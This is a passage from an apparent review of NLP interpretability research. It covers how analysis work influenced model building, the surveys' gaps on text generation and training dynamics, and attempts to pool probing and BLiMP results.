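None of the surveys measured how much analysis research had changed the way people build NLP systems. Belinkov asked this about probing and found few successful examples. In one, researchers redesigned a question-answering model so that its lower layers process the question and the passage separately, based on evidence that lower layers focus on local features and higher layers on global ones. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured the influence of analysis research as a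 whole with a citation network of 185,384 papers and a questionnaire answered by 138 people. They built the network starting from all papers at the ACL and EMNLP conferences from 2018 to 2023. The number of papers in the conferences' interpretability and analysis category grew from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, and most citations to these papers came from outside the category.

More than a third of the papers on other topics that drew heavily on the most cited analysis papers proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other topics did not rely heavily on any analysis paper. Most respondents thought that progress in NLP would have been slower without analysis research, but not impossible. Those who worked on analysis rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

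This is good evidence that other researchers read the work, but weaker evidence that it shaped the leading models. Mosbach and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out the BlackboxNLP workshop, machine learning conferences and the mechanistic community's blog posts. Their citation network therefore has much the same gap as the surveys, although some questionnaire respondents mentioned blog posts.

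Waldis and colleagues compared the citations each probing study received from other probing studies with all its other citations, and found an average ratio of 0.1. A ratio that low means that most citations came from outside probing, which agrees with Mosbach and colleagues. Yet Waldis and colleagues seem to conclude that other fields paid little attention to this research. Their better evidence for this is that only 16 of the 274 studies had more than 200 outside citations.

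### Text generation and training

The surveys contain little about models that write long texts. Belinkov and Glass note that adversarial work on text generation was mainly about translation. In 2018 few models could write a coherent page, so there was not much else to survey.

The methods are also built around single predictions, such as a label or the next word. Even two-word answers cause difficulties. To compare "was caring" with "was screaming", Vig and colleagues had to combine the probabilities of each word. They used the geometric mean for GPT-2, but BERT doesn't predict words in order, so they tried several scoring methods. A few heads in BERT large accounted for most of the effect under one method, but not under another. Explaining a whole paragraph would involve hundreds of word predictions, each dependent on the words already written.

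None of the five surveys made learning over the course of training a separate category, although Rumelhart and McClelland had tracked it in 1986. Probing a finished model can't show when the model learned a property, or what it relied on before then. Saphra and Wiegreffe list training dynamics among the mechanistic community's characteristic interests, but also cite NLP studies of it from 2019 and 2020, so there was a little work for the surveys of 2020 and 2021 to cover. Google had released BERT without the intermediate versions that such a study requires. By 2023, Chang and Bergen could report in a review that language models acquire syntactic representations early in pre-training.

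### Combining results

None of the five surveys tried to combine results from many studies into one estimate for a linguistic property, as medical reviews can often do for a drug's effect. Graichen and colleagues set out to summarize what Transformers learn about syntax from all 1,015 results in their database, but gave up because the studies differed too much in their concepts and methods. For example, Graichen and colleagues treat negation and negative polarity items as partly syntactic, while Waldis and colleagues put negation under reasoning and negative polarity items under semantics. Some articles did not give the full name of the model they tested.

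The surveys of 2019 to 2022 had less data and would have faced the same difficulty in pooling results, so the omission is understandable. But they could have included totals of the languages and models in each study, which would have shown the concentration on English and BERT years earlier.

When Mosbach and colleagues asked people what analysis research lacked, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified picture, and a tenth mentioned agreement on reliable methods. New reviews still appear, but they have settled neither. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) again survey what language models encode about linguistic properties, focusing on probing classifiers. Probing has become less common in the database that Graichen and colleagues compiled, where the number of studies that probed BERT-like models fell from 24 in 2022 to nine in 2023. Graichen and colleagues suggest that Belinkov's criticism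 contributed. The timing fits, but researchers were also turning from BERT to left-to-right models in those years.

Graichen and colleagues combined the BLiMP scores from 25 papers. The average was 72%, where guessing gives 50%, but it covers both weak and strong models. RoBERTa large, the best model with complete results, matched or beat people on seven of 11 kinds of sentence. The comparison between phenomena is more useful than the average. Median scores were above 85% for agreement but below 75% for phenomena that depend more on meaning, such as quantifiers and negative polarity items. Only 11 of the 25 papers gave scores for separate phenomena, so an extra table in each of the other 14 would have more than doubled the number of papers in that comparison.
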